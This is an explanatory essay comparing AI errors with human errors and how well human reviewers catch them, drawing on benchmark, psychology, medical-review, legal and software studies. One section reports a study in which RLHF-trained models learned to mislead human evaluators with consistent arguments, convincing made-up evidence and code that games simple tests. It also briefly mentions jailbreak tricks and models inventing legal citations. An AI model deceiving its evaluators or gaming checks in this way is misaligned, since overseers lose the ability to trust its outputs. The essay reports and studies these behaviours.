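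Estimates of d′ also need a lot of data. With 100 sound and 100 nonsense questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.0 to 3.0 for Model A and from 1.4 to 2.4 for Model B. These intervals overlap, and the difference between the models would not be statistically significant, though it would be with 300 questions of each kind. Doubling BullshitBench with 100 sound questions would therefore be enough to detect a model that rejects everything, but not to rank models with similar d′.

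### Holding a tool to a standard of reliability

A human baseline may not be relevant to a buyer. A calculator that makes errors is faulty even if people are worse at long division. A doctor who relies on a patient summary needs to know how many of its statements are false, even if a tired colleague might have made as many mistakes. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake for thousands of people before anyone notices.

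This is a good argument against treating average human performance as a pass mark. It is particularly strong when the human figure comes from trick questions. A medical tool that misses 40% of the false premises in patients' questions is not acceptable just because 40% of people miss a carefully chosen false word.

The penalty of 9 for wrong answers on SimpleQA implies a reliability standard: at least 90% of attempted answers should be right. None of the models in the 2024 study met this standard, but Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty somewhat arbitrary. A better method is to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the tool should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

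Human performance becomes relevant again when the alternative to the tool is a person. Suppose a hospital's staff make mistakes in 4% of summaries, a model makes equally serious ones in 2%, and the hospital insists on 1%. If the hospital rejects the model, its patients' summaries will still have mistakes 4% of the time. The right baseline here is the hospital's current staff, working with their usual tools, workload and checks, not students in a laboratory or online workers.

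A reliability standard also cannot settle arguments like Hofstadter's about what a model's mistakes reveal. If competent people make the same mistake under the same conditions, the mistake alone does not prove that the model lacks understanding, even if it is a good reason not to buy the product.

Whichever standard a buyer chooses, the benchmark must be accurate enough to test it. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or reference answers are faulty, so SimpleQA could not show whether a model was right 99% of the time.

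## Deciding whether a model's errors are unlike human errors

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ from human errors more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. Casinos rotate dealers because people get careless when they do one task for too long, and hospitals count surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. Schneier and Sanders worry that such checks, which are designed for the mistakes people usually make, may fail against mistakes that follow another pattern.

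The strong form of the claim is that AI errors differ from human ones in where they occur, how confidently they are stated and what they look like. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. A language model's mistakes are spread more evenly, and it might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. People who are bad at calculus also often say "I don't know", whereas a model's answers sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A model may also explain correctly what makes a product profitable, then suddenly show no grasp of what money is.

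Schneier and Sanders also concede several similarities between models and people. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Models overuse familiar answers such as "America", perhaps in the same way that people rely on whatever comes to mind first. Many tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as claiming to be someone else, would also work on a person, though others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters, would not.

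Each part of the claim can be tested:

| Claim | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors do not cluster | Error rates across topics and questions | The topic barely helps to predict where a model will fail |
| Errors come without signs of ignorance | Confidence and "don't know" answers, in people and models | People hedge more when they are wrong, and models do not |
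| Errors are weird | Wrong answers from people and models to the same questions | People rarely give the model's wrong answers |

The claim about clustering combines two ideas, predictability and similarity to human error, but a model's errors can be predictable without resembling human ones. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays implies that models should fail most on facts that rarely appear in their training text, which is a kind of edge of knowledge. Whether errors are predictable also matters for one of Schneier and Sanders's proposed remedies, asking a model the same question several times in different words. This should work well if errors are random, but a model that fails on the same questions every time will mostly repeat its mistake.

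The claim that people admit ignorance and models do not is too general. Models differ widely in how readily they admit it, as the SimpleQA results showed. People do not always admit it, and their confidence is a better warning of some errors than of others. People who explained a choice they had not made sounded as certain as people explaining a real one, but people who fell for Moses-type questions were less confident than people who correctly answered undistorted ones.

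### The same argument applied to people

Scott Alexander made the opposing case in *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a 2025 satire on Astral Codex Ten. God appears on a podcast to praise human beings, and Iblis, the devil in Islam, denies that they understand anything. Iblis has met a human who can solve familiar school problems but not an unfamiliar one that needs the same mathematics. Another cannot see that two things weigh the same when each weighs a pound, apparently misled by the word "bricks". Iblis concludes that humans are "obligate bullshitters" who match patterns without any model of the world. God responds with excuses an AI developer might make, such as that the human had no scratchpad or that Iblis tested an obsolete version.

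The satire is a good answer to anyone who infers from a list of silly mistakes that a system understands nothing, because people make silly mistakes about weight and still understand it. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here too. But the satire doesn't show that models understand things, or that their mistakes resemble ours. Iblis picks the most embarrassing examples, which are weak evidence of how people usually go wrong. The chatbot advice to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, which Schneier and Sanders mention, is likewise weak evidence of how models usually go wrong. To compare the usual errors, researchers have to give people and models the same questions and count all the mistakes.

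### Measuring whether errors fall on the same questions

Two respondents who are usually right will agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing in common. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, originally to compare people with image-recognition models. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ, to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

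κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two respondents' accuracies, and "agreement" means that both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. A κ of 0 means they fail together as often as chance predicts. A positive κ means they tend to fail on the same questions, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different ones.

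Suppose a person gets 71% of 200 questions right, a model gets 87% right, and they agree on 75%:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 133 | 9 |
| Person wrong | 41 | 17 |

The expected agreement is 0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13 ≈ 0.655, so κ = (0.75 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655) ≈ 0.27. The observed agreement of 75% is only 9.5 points above the 65.5% that unrelated errors would have produced. The errors still overlap more than we would expect by chance, since both respondents missed 17 of the questions and the expected number is seven or eight.

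Whether a κ of 0.27 is high or low depends on the maximum these two respondents could reach, which is about 0.54. The person makes more mistakes than the model, so κ would fall short of 1 even if the person also missed every question the model missed.

Whether a model's errors are unlike human errors also depends on how much people agree with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, found an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of people, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812. *LAION-C* (2025) found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models classifying images, and concluded that the differences were still quite large. Many of those values would have been ordinary for two people in the shape study. The tasks were different, so this does not refute *LAION-C*'s conclusion, but it shows why a κ between people and a model should be compared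 with a κ between people on the same items. Neither study can provide a κ between people for written questions.

Even a κ as high as the human one is limited evidence that the model's errors resemble human errors. Some questions are harder for almost any respondent, which raises κ without any deeper similarity. The estimate is also imprecise. In the example, even 200 questions give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.4.

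Above all, κ doesn't measure how the wrong answers differ. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compared a vision-language model, LLaVA, with patients who had lost some of their ability to speak, on naming 175 pictures. For seven of the ten hardest pictures, the patients' most common error was to say something that isn't a word. LLaVA usually gave no answer or a word with a related meaning. κ would count these errors as agreement because the patients and LLaVA both failed on the same picture.

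### Everyday reasoning

The accuracies in the worked example come from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026). The 75% agreement is invented, because Studdiford and Lupyan report correlations instead of κ. They asked 142 people and 46 models about simple causes and effects. In each of 433 short scenarios, the respondent chose the more likely of two words to fill a gap. People were right 71% of the time.

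People and models tended to fail on the same kinds of scenario. For example, if Chicago is north of someone who turns around, it is still north of them. People answered questions like this correctly 64% of the time for distant places, but only 58% of the time for nearby objects such as a painting. Models showed a similar difference. Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best, and its results across 22 groups of questions correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

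This correlation slightly overstates the similarity, because Studdiford and Lupyan picked the best match from dozens of models, and averages over groups hide disagreement about individual questions. They also compared the model with individual people. In 15 of the 22 groups, other people's average answers did not predict a person's answers significantly better than the model did. But each group had only about 20 questions, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

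Inattention does not explain the human errors. When a second set of participants later saw the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even justify them. Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable, though. Asked what happens to coffee on a table after someone turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that it gets colder. Fewer than 1% gave that answer when the coffee was replaced by stew. They may have assumed that the person was about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention the stove. A model that gives the same answer as they did has matched people's assumptions about stories as much as their mistakes.

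The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, but their results predicted human accuracy less well than those of Gemma, which scored only 61%. This is partly because a model that makes few mistakes has few to share with people, and Studdiford and Lupyan's measure does not correct for accuracy as κ does. There were also signs that the questions people found difficult were harder for the stronger models too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for these questions, even though it usually got them right.

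### Puzzles and memory

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied harder problems, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They compared the mistakes of more than 1,700 people who had attempted these puzzles with those of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the second model at three levels of reasoning effort.

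Researchers looked for the rule that might lie behind each wrong answer by taking a short program that solves the puzzle and having an AI model edit it until it produced the wrong grid. This worked for about half of the errors. In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the rarest shape red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape instead, following a rule that fits the first two examples but fails on the third. Using the wrong feature like this was the most common kind of error for people (45%) and for every version of the models (43% to 64%). Both people and models also tended to adopt rules simpler than the correct one.

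But people and models failed on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates on individual puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between versions of the models. The higher figures are partly expected, because three of the four versions were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The models' errors did cluster on particular puzzles, which contradicts Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors don't cluster, but people's experience would be a poor guide to which puzzles those were.

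LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the edited programs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the model versions that were less accurate than people. For the two versions that were more accurate than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. The stronger models' errors therefore looked more human, though the classifiers also had fewer of those errors to learn from. Studdiford and Lupyan found that stronger models were less human-like, but the results are compatible because they studied which questions produce mistakes rather than what the mistakes look like.

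The researchers discarded most answers that were wrong in only one or two squares, so these results largely exclude small slips. *ARCANA* (2026) looked at such slips in similar puzzles. A person who had found the right rule left out one square of a fish's tail, which is easy to overlook. A language model shifted part of a pattern by one column and broke up a picture of a cup, which a person would probably have noticed at once. The model's error is the kind of weirdness that Schneier and Sanders describe, but a few examples cannot show how common such errors are.

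People make many mistakes on memory tasks that models rarely make. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten such tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of about seven digits, while every model repeated all 20 digits of the longest list. When the researchers told the models to imitate someone with a limited memory, the models made errors, but these differed from human errors. When people got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for the models, which typically changed a digit or two in the middle. After one wrong digit, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models.

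The models made these errors when asked to imitate human ones, so the errors are weak evidence of how the models fail when the goal is a correct answer. They do show that a model can match people's scores without making the same mistakes. Another method made the models answer from four short notes. This brought their scores closer to human ones, but the models often cut the lists short, which people seldom did.

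### The claim that language errors are non-human

The best-known evidence that models make unhuman errors in language comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) gave seven models and 400 people 40 questions, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The models as a group did no better than chance, although GPT-4 answered 83% correctly. People did better, and they changed their answers less often when they saw a question again.

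Dentella and colleagues also describe the models' errors as "distinctly non-human". When GPT-3 tried to correct a complicated sentence, it wrote that a nurse had hired a patient. Gemini was told that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, but replied that it was impossible to say whether Franck had been read to. Few people would make either mistake. Gemini's answer is also a counterexample to the idea that models are always confident when they are wrong, since it expressed doubt about something that was clear.

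Other examples in the same paper are much weaker evidence that models' errors are unlike human ones, because they regularly fool people too. They include the sentence about more people having been to Russia and the question about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. Dentella and colleagues reply that people can get such sentences right when they reflect, and that nothing comparable explains models' errors. But reflection often fails, as Beucler and colleagues found when their participants got most Moses-type questions wrong even without a time limit.

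Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, repeated the test with 120 people and found lower human scores. People who could look back at the statements were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for those who could not. Two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, did better than both groups. The comparison with people who could look back is fairer, because the models could also see the whole text. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the other comparison, arguing that people normally understand language without rereading it.

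They also found that people and some of the weaker models had trouble with the same questions. For example, someone told that Molly kissed Donna may answer "yes" when asked if Molly was kissed, since kissing is often mutual, but the official answer is "no". The scoring also added to the apparent gap between people and models. Rakshit and colleagues had other people check 840 of the models' longer answers, and a large majority of the checkers accepted 191 that the original study had marked wrong and rejected only 54 that it had marked right.

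Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven sentences that either GPT-3 and ChatGPT had supposedly misjudged or linguists use to test such judgements. People's average ratings disagreed with the official judgement on six of them. The cutoff for counting a sentence as grammatical was 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint of 4, which made it a little easier for a sentence to pass. Still, researchers need to test people on the same sentences before they can call a model's error non-human.

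The original claim now rests mainly on the finding that models change their answers. In a later study, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) found that GPT-4 judged grammar more accurately than people (80% against 76%) but switched answers between repetitions more often (12.5% of the time against 9.6%). This difference is small, and developers can make a model more consistent by reducing the randomness in how it chooses words, so changing answers is weak evidence that a model's mind is unlike a human's.

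### Why the same wrong answer can have different causes

Checking whether people and models choose the same wrong answer is a stricter test than κ. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 school and college questions, each with one correct option and three wrong ones. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about 50% to 59% of the time. Picking a wrong option at random would have matched 33% of the time.

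Students disagree with each other too, so a model that always chose their most common wrong answer would not be more human. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the last, so only 46% of the students who are wrong choose the most common wrong answer. If real questions are similar, the models, when wrong, chose the most common wrong answer about as often as students did, or slightly more often. However, a multiple-choice test limits how strange a model's errors can be, because the model can only choose from the options the examiner has listed.

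A shared wrong answer also doesn't show how the people or the model arrived at it. Students may choose an option because of a misconception, while a model may choose it because its wording resembles the question. LeGris and colleagues ran into the same problem with their puzzles, where two different programs could produce a typical wrong grid. In one puzzle, the solver should turn each coloured dot into a larger square of a new colour, but in the wrong answer the centre keeps its old colour. The solver could have produced this same grid by thinking that the rule applies only to the background or by forgetting to fill in the middle.

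Researchers can sometimes separate the causes by changing the question. If a model answers "two" to the Moses question, each of the following explanations predicts something different:

| Possible cause | Change to make | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Loose matching between related ideas | Use a false name less like the right one | The error becomes less common |
| Reluctance to correct the user | Ask explicitly for corrections | The error mostly disappears |
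| Recall of a familiar question | Ask a new question with an equally close false word | The error becomes less common |
| Missing knowledge | Ask who built the ark | The model gives a wrong answer |

People's errors pass the test for loose matching, because less related names fool them less often and many people still answer "two" even when told to object. The evidence for ChatGPT is much weaker, because it mattered little how closely the false word was related to the correct one. A model's error may also have several causes at once, in which case no single change would remove it.

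Researchers can go further with models by interfering with the mechanism. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off individual attention heads, the components through which a model uses information from earlier words. Switching off the heads that responded most to particular objects, such as paintings or mountains, made the model's answers less human-like. Switching off those that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that models resemble people because both match patterns. This is good evidence about the models, but nobody can do the same experiment on a person. The claim that people's errors have a similar cause still rests on the similarity of the errors, and that inference is uncertain because the same grid can be produced in two ways.

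### A judgement for each kind of error

The evidence does not support one answer for all AI errors:

| Kind of error | How human is it? | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a false word or a senseless sentence | Similar on the surface, but the cause may differ | Mostly old models |
| Misjudging everyday causes and effects | Similar in weaker models; stronger ones avoid many human mistakes | No correction for accuracy |
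| Finding the wrong rule in a grid puzzle | Similar kinds of mistake, but on different puzzles | Half of the errors remain unexplained |
| Forgetting a short list | Unlike: models seldom forget unless told to | Only imitated errors to compare |
| Inventing a source | Probably unlike | No comparable human figures |

The last row matters most to anyone tempted to excuse a model because people fall for the Moses illusion. In that illusion, the question already contains the mistake, and the answer "two" adds nothing false about Noah. A model that invents a citation supplies the false details itself, and the question may contain no error. Two systems could be equally bad at noticing false names and still differ greatly in how often they invent references.

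Human errors in references probably also differ from models' errors. Someone citing from memory may give the wrong year for a real article or confuse two authors with similar names, but a reader can still find the article. Models can make these errors too, but they can also invent articles, so counting every incorrect reference as a "hallucination" would hide the difference between the two kinds of error.

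Researchers could compare specialists and models directly by asking both for references from memory, then separating garbled references to real works from complete inventions. If specialists also invented whole articles at a similar rate, without meaning to deceive, this error would be more human than it seems. Until then, the invented citation is the strongest remaining candidate for an error unlike human ones, and the Moses illusion is not evidence against that view.

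## Relying on readers to catch AI errors

An invented citation does harm only if it gets past the person who approves the text. A hospital or law firm that relies on a reviewer needs to know what share of errors the reviewer will miss. Constantin's skimming acquaintances and the ordinary readers who overlooked contradictions in short passages are a poor guide to that share because catching errors was not their job, but experiments on experts are a better one.

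### Experts and planted errors

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) took a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, inserted eight errors, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the errors on average, a miss rate of 75%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference.

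Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger version with more than 600 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, so they missed roughly 70% of them.

Both studies counted the errors reviewers mentioned, which may be fewer than they noticed. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no point in listing a third. But this can't fully explain the unreported errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejecting Schroter and colleagues' papers reported fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Readers who approve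 a text tend to be those who missed the most errors, so an approved text may contain more errors than the average miss rate implies.

Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, though some may not have thought it their job to look for them.

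Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI text in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The doctors missed 66.6% of these faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

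Because the study used only four faulty drafts, the result depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show whether patients would have received better advice without the AI.

Readers sometimes do much better. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from recorded speech, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition mistakes often produce words that make no sense in context, and a doctor who was at the appointment can remember what the patient said. The review warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

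It is reasonable to start by assuming that readers miss two thirds of plausible errors in professional text. That is much higher than the rate of about 33% that one might take from the Moses experiments. It also measures something slightly different, because none of the studies behind it checked whether each reader knew enough to catch each error, so it can include errors missed through ignorance as well as inattention. This makes it more useful for planning a check, since both kinds of missed error do the same harm.

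### When people adopt a wrong answer

A journal reviewer looks for faults in someone else's work, whereas many people consult an AI because they want an answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem, along with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some problems correctly and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

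In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the problems, and when they did, they adopted 79.8% of its wrong answers.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates how persuasive the chatbot was. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people without it also got more than half of the problems wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, though it probably understates the effect on those who consulted the chatbot, because it includes problems on which people ignored it.

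The third experiment tested whether people could do better. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, the published rates give these values of d′ and c:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
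|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Payment and feedback made people much better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, not just more willing to object, but they still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show which of the two helped. Immediate feedback is also rare in real work, where a lawyer who approves a false statement may not find out for months.

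People's confidence was not a useful warning of the chatbot's errors. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. People who trusted AI more also adopted more of its wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that this is awkward for employers, because the people keenest to use AI may be the least likely to question it.

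People are also less willing to say "I don't know" when an AI offers an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose an AI model that nearly always answered these questions wrong. In their first experiment, people said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

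The AI also made people less accurate and more confident. In one experiment, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one had only a small effect. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with the AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%.

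Most of these people probably did not know the answer, so few of them fell for a semantic illusion. They may also have had good reason to trust a chatbot that would usually be right about other things. The finding still matters for checking, because an organisation can use "I don't know" responses to identify statements that need a better-informed reader. If people stop admitting that they don't know, unverified false statements will look the same as verified statements.

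### Models trained to win approval

How often readers miss a model's errors also depends on how developers trained it. Many train models on human approval, so a model may learn to produce errors that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One, trained on two different sets of human judgements, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other, trained on a simple simulation of how people check code, wrote programs.

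Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they approved an output that was wrong:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
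| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. Each question had two possible answers, so readers guessing at random would have approved about half of the wrong ones. Readers who judged the trained models' answers approved more than half of the wrong ones.

The readers' comments help explain why. Before training, the first model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which alerted readers to its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

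These were small models by the standards of 2024, and the readers were short of time. The programming model was also rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so it is not surprising that it got better at passing easy tests. We therefore can't infer from the study how often people miss a 2026 model's errors, but it does show that a miss rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor, even if the two are equally accurate.

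### Invented citations that got through

The clearest examples of professionals letting invented sources through come from court cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief containing legal authorities that an AI had made up. The judge fined two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

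A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT invented for the appeal.

These cases can't provide a miss rate, because they came to light when somebody eventually checked, and there is no count of the inventions that lawyers removed before filing or that no court has noticed. But they show that the number of people who sign a document is a poor measure of how many have checked it.

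Invented sources also differ from the Moses illusion in that the name of an invented case need not contain anything a knowledgeable reader would recognise as wrong. A lawyer could read it carefully and still have no reason to object. A lawyer who looks the case up will nearly always discover that it doesn't exist, so the miss rate for invented sources is mostly the share that nobody looks up.

### What a second reader adds

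If a report contains 20 errors and its reader misses 33% of them, about half the rate of the doctors and journal reviewers, about seven errors remain. A second reader who also misses 33% would leave about two if their misses are unrelated to the first reader's, but all seven if they miss the same errors.

Most pairs of readers probably fall somewhere in between. When both have the same miss rate, error consistency (κ) shows where:

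errors left = n × [m² + κ × m × (1 − m)]

Here n is the number of errors and m is each reader's miss rate. If κ is 0, the misses are unrelated and the formula reduces to n × m². If κ is 1, the second reader catches nothing new and the formula reduces to n × m.

| Each reader's miss rate | Left after one reader | After two, κ = 0 | After two, κ = 0.3 | After two, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
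| 67% | 13 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

At the doctors' miss rate, two independent readers would together still miss nearly half of the errors. Bringing the expected number of missed errors below one would take eight independent readers, compared with three at a miss rate of 33%.

Readers can miss the same errors without speaking to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose everyone catches ten obvious errors out of the 20, and each reader misses two thirds of the other ten. The average miss rate is still 33%, and the first reader still misses about seven errors. But all seven are hard to see, so the second reader misses four or five of them instead of two.

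A second reader may also read less carefully because someone has already read the text, or may have too little time, like the local counsel in Delaware. In court, the opposing lawyer normally has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and so is a more independent check than a colleague. This check can weaken if both sides rely on AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.

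### Why readers miss rare errors more often

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People also catch a larger share of false words in questions when those words are more common, which seems to be the same effect.

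One reason is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they object. Signal detection theory shows why this is sensible for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best threshold is:

c = (1 / d′) × ln[ (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

Here p is the share of items that are wrong, and ln is the natural logarithm. As errors become rarer, (1 − p) / p grows and the best threshold rises. For a reader with a d′ of 2 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the formula gives:

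| Share of statements that are wrong | Best threshold (c) | Errors missed | Sound statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reader is equally skilled in every row. When only 1% of the statements are wrong, nearly every doubt is a false alarm, so the reader does best to ignore all but the strongest. Real readers do not follow the formula exactly, but it explains why telling them to be careful may achieve little. It would be clearer to tell them how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 10% of statements are wrong and a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold falls back to 0 and the reader misses only 16% of the errors.

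A more accurate model's remaining errors are therefore harder to catch, but fewer errors get through overall. Among 1,000 statements, the reader in the table would miss about 54 errors if 10% of the statements were wrong and about nine if 1% were. A tenfold reduction in the model's errors would thus reduce missed errors about sixfold.

The experiments on experts may also overstate how well readers catch errors, because the errors in them were so frequent. Four of the 18 drafts that the doctors read (22%) were faulty, and Godlee and colleagues put eight errors into one paper. If a hospital's AI makes a mistake in one draft out of a hundred, doctors could well miss more than two thirds of the mistakes.

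### Where readers do better

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether a person or an AI wrote each of 300 articles. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article. They noticed typical AI vocabulary and subtler features such as formality and a lack of originality.

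This is strong evidence that experience with AI text can teach people what to look for. However, these people were identifying who wrote the text, which is a different task from finding its errors. A fluent false sentence may have the same style as a fluent true one. Recognising AI text mainly helps readers decide which documents need checking, and it doesn't help a doctor who already knows that an AI wrote the draft.

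Evidence from software suggests that output can rise without a higher rate of errors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests (code changes that colleagues can review before accepting) rose from 21 to 44 per active developer, yet the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

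A revert shows that someone noticed a problem and chose to undo the change. Revert counts therefore leave out errors that nobody has noticed and those that developers fix without undoing the whole change. He et al. also point out that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Even when the share of changes that are reverted stays steady, the number of reverts grows with the total number of changes. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests rose about 1.8-fold.

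Human readers may not deserve the credit for the steady share either, because they were checking less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Better models, automated reviewers and software tests could all have helped keep errors down. The company was unusually keen on AI and had many new code repositories, so other companies' experience may differ.

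Falling review rates matter because readers cannot catch errors in something they have not read. If people review 68% of the changes and miss 33% of the errors in those, 54% of all errors go uncaught. If only reviews with a written comment involve real checking, the figure rises to 86%. That is probably too high, since someone may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

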